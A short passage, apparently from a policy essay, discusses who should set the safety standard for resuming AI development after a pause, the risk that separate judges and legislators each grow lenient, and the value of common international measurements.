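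Whoever is most independent of the developer should set the standard. Legislators could specify the harm and its tolerable probability, as a few regulators in other industries have done, and let a technical body decide what evidence is good enough. Or they could write the standard in words instead of as a probability, such as a ban on resuming while any single failure could lead to a catastrophe. A developer couldn't rewrite either standard during a pause.

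Separating the powers can make both sides too lenient. Outside judges may approve a weak case because they assume the legislature's limit has a generous margin, and legislators may set a lax limit because they expect the judges to be strict. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing a worked example of a case that passes and one that fails. International differences are harder to deal with. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the day after the September incident, called for national and international standards, with common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. Common measurements would let a reviewer in one country use test results from another, even if the two governments tolerated different levels of risk.
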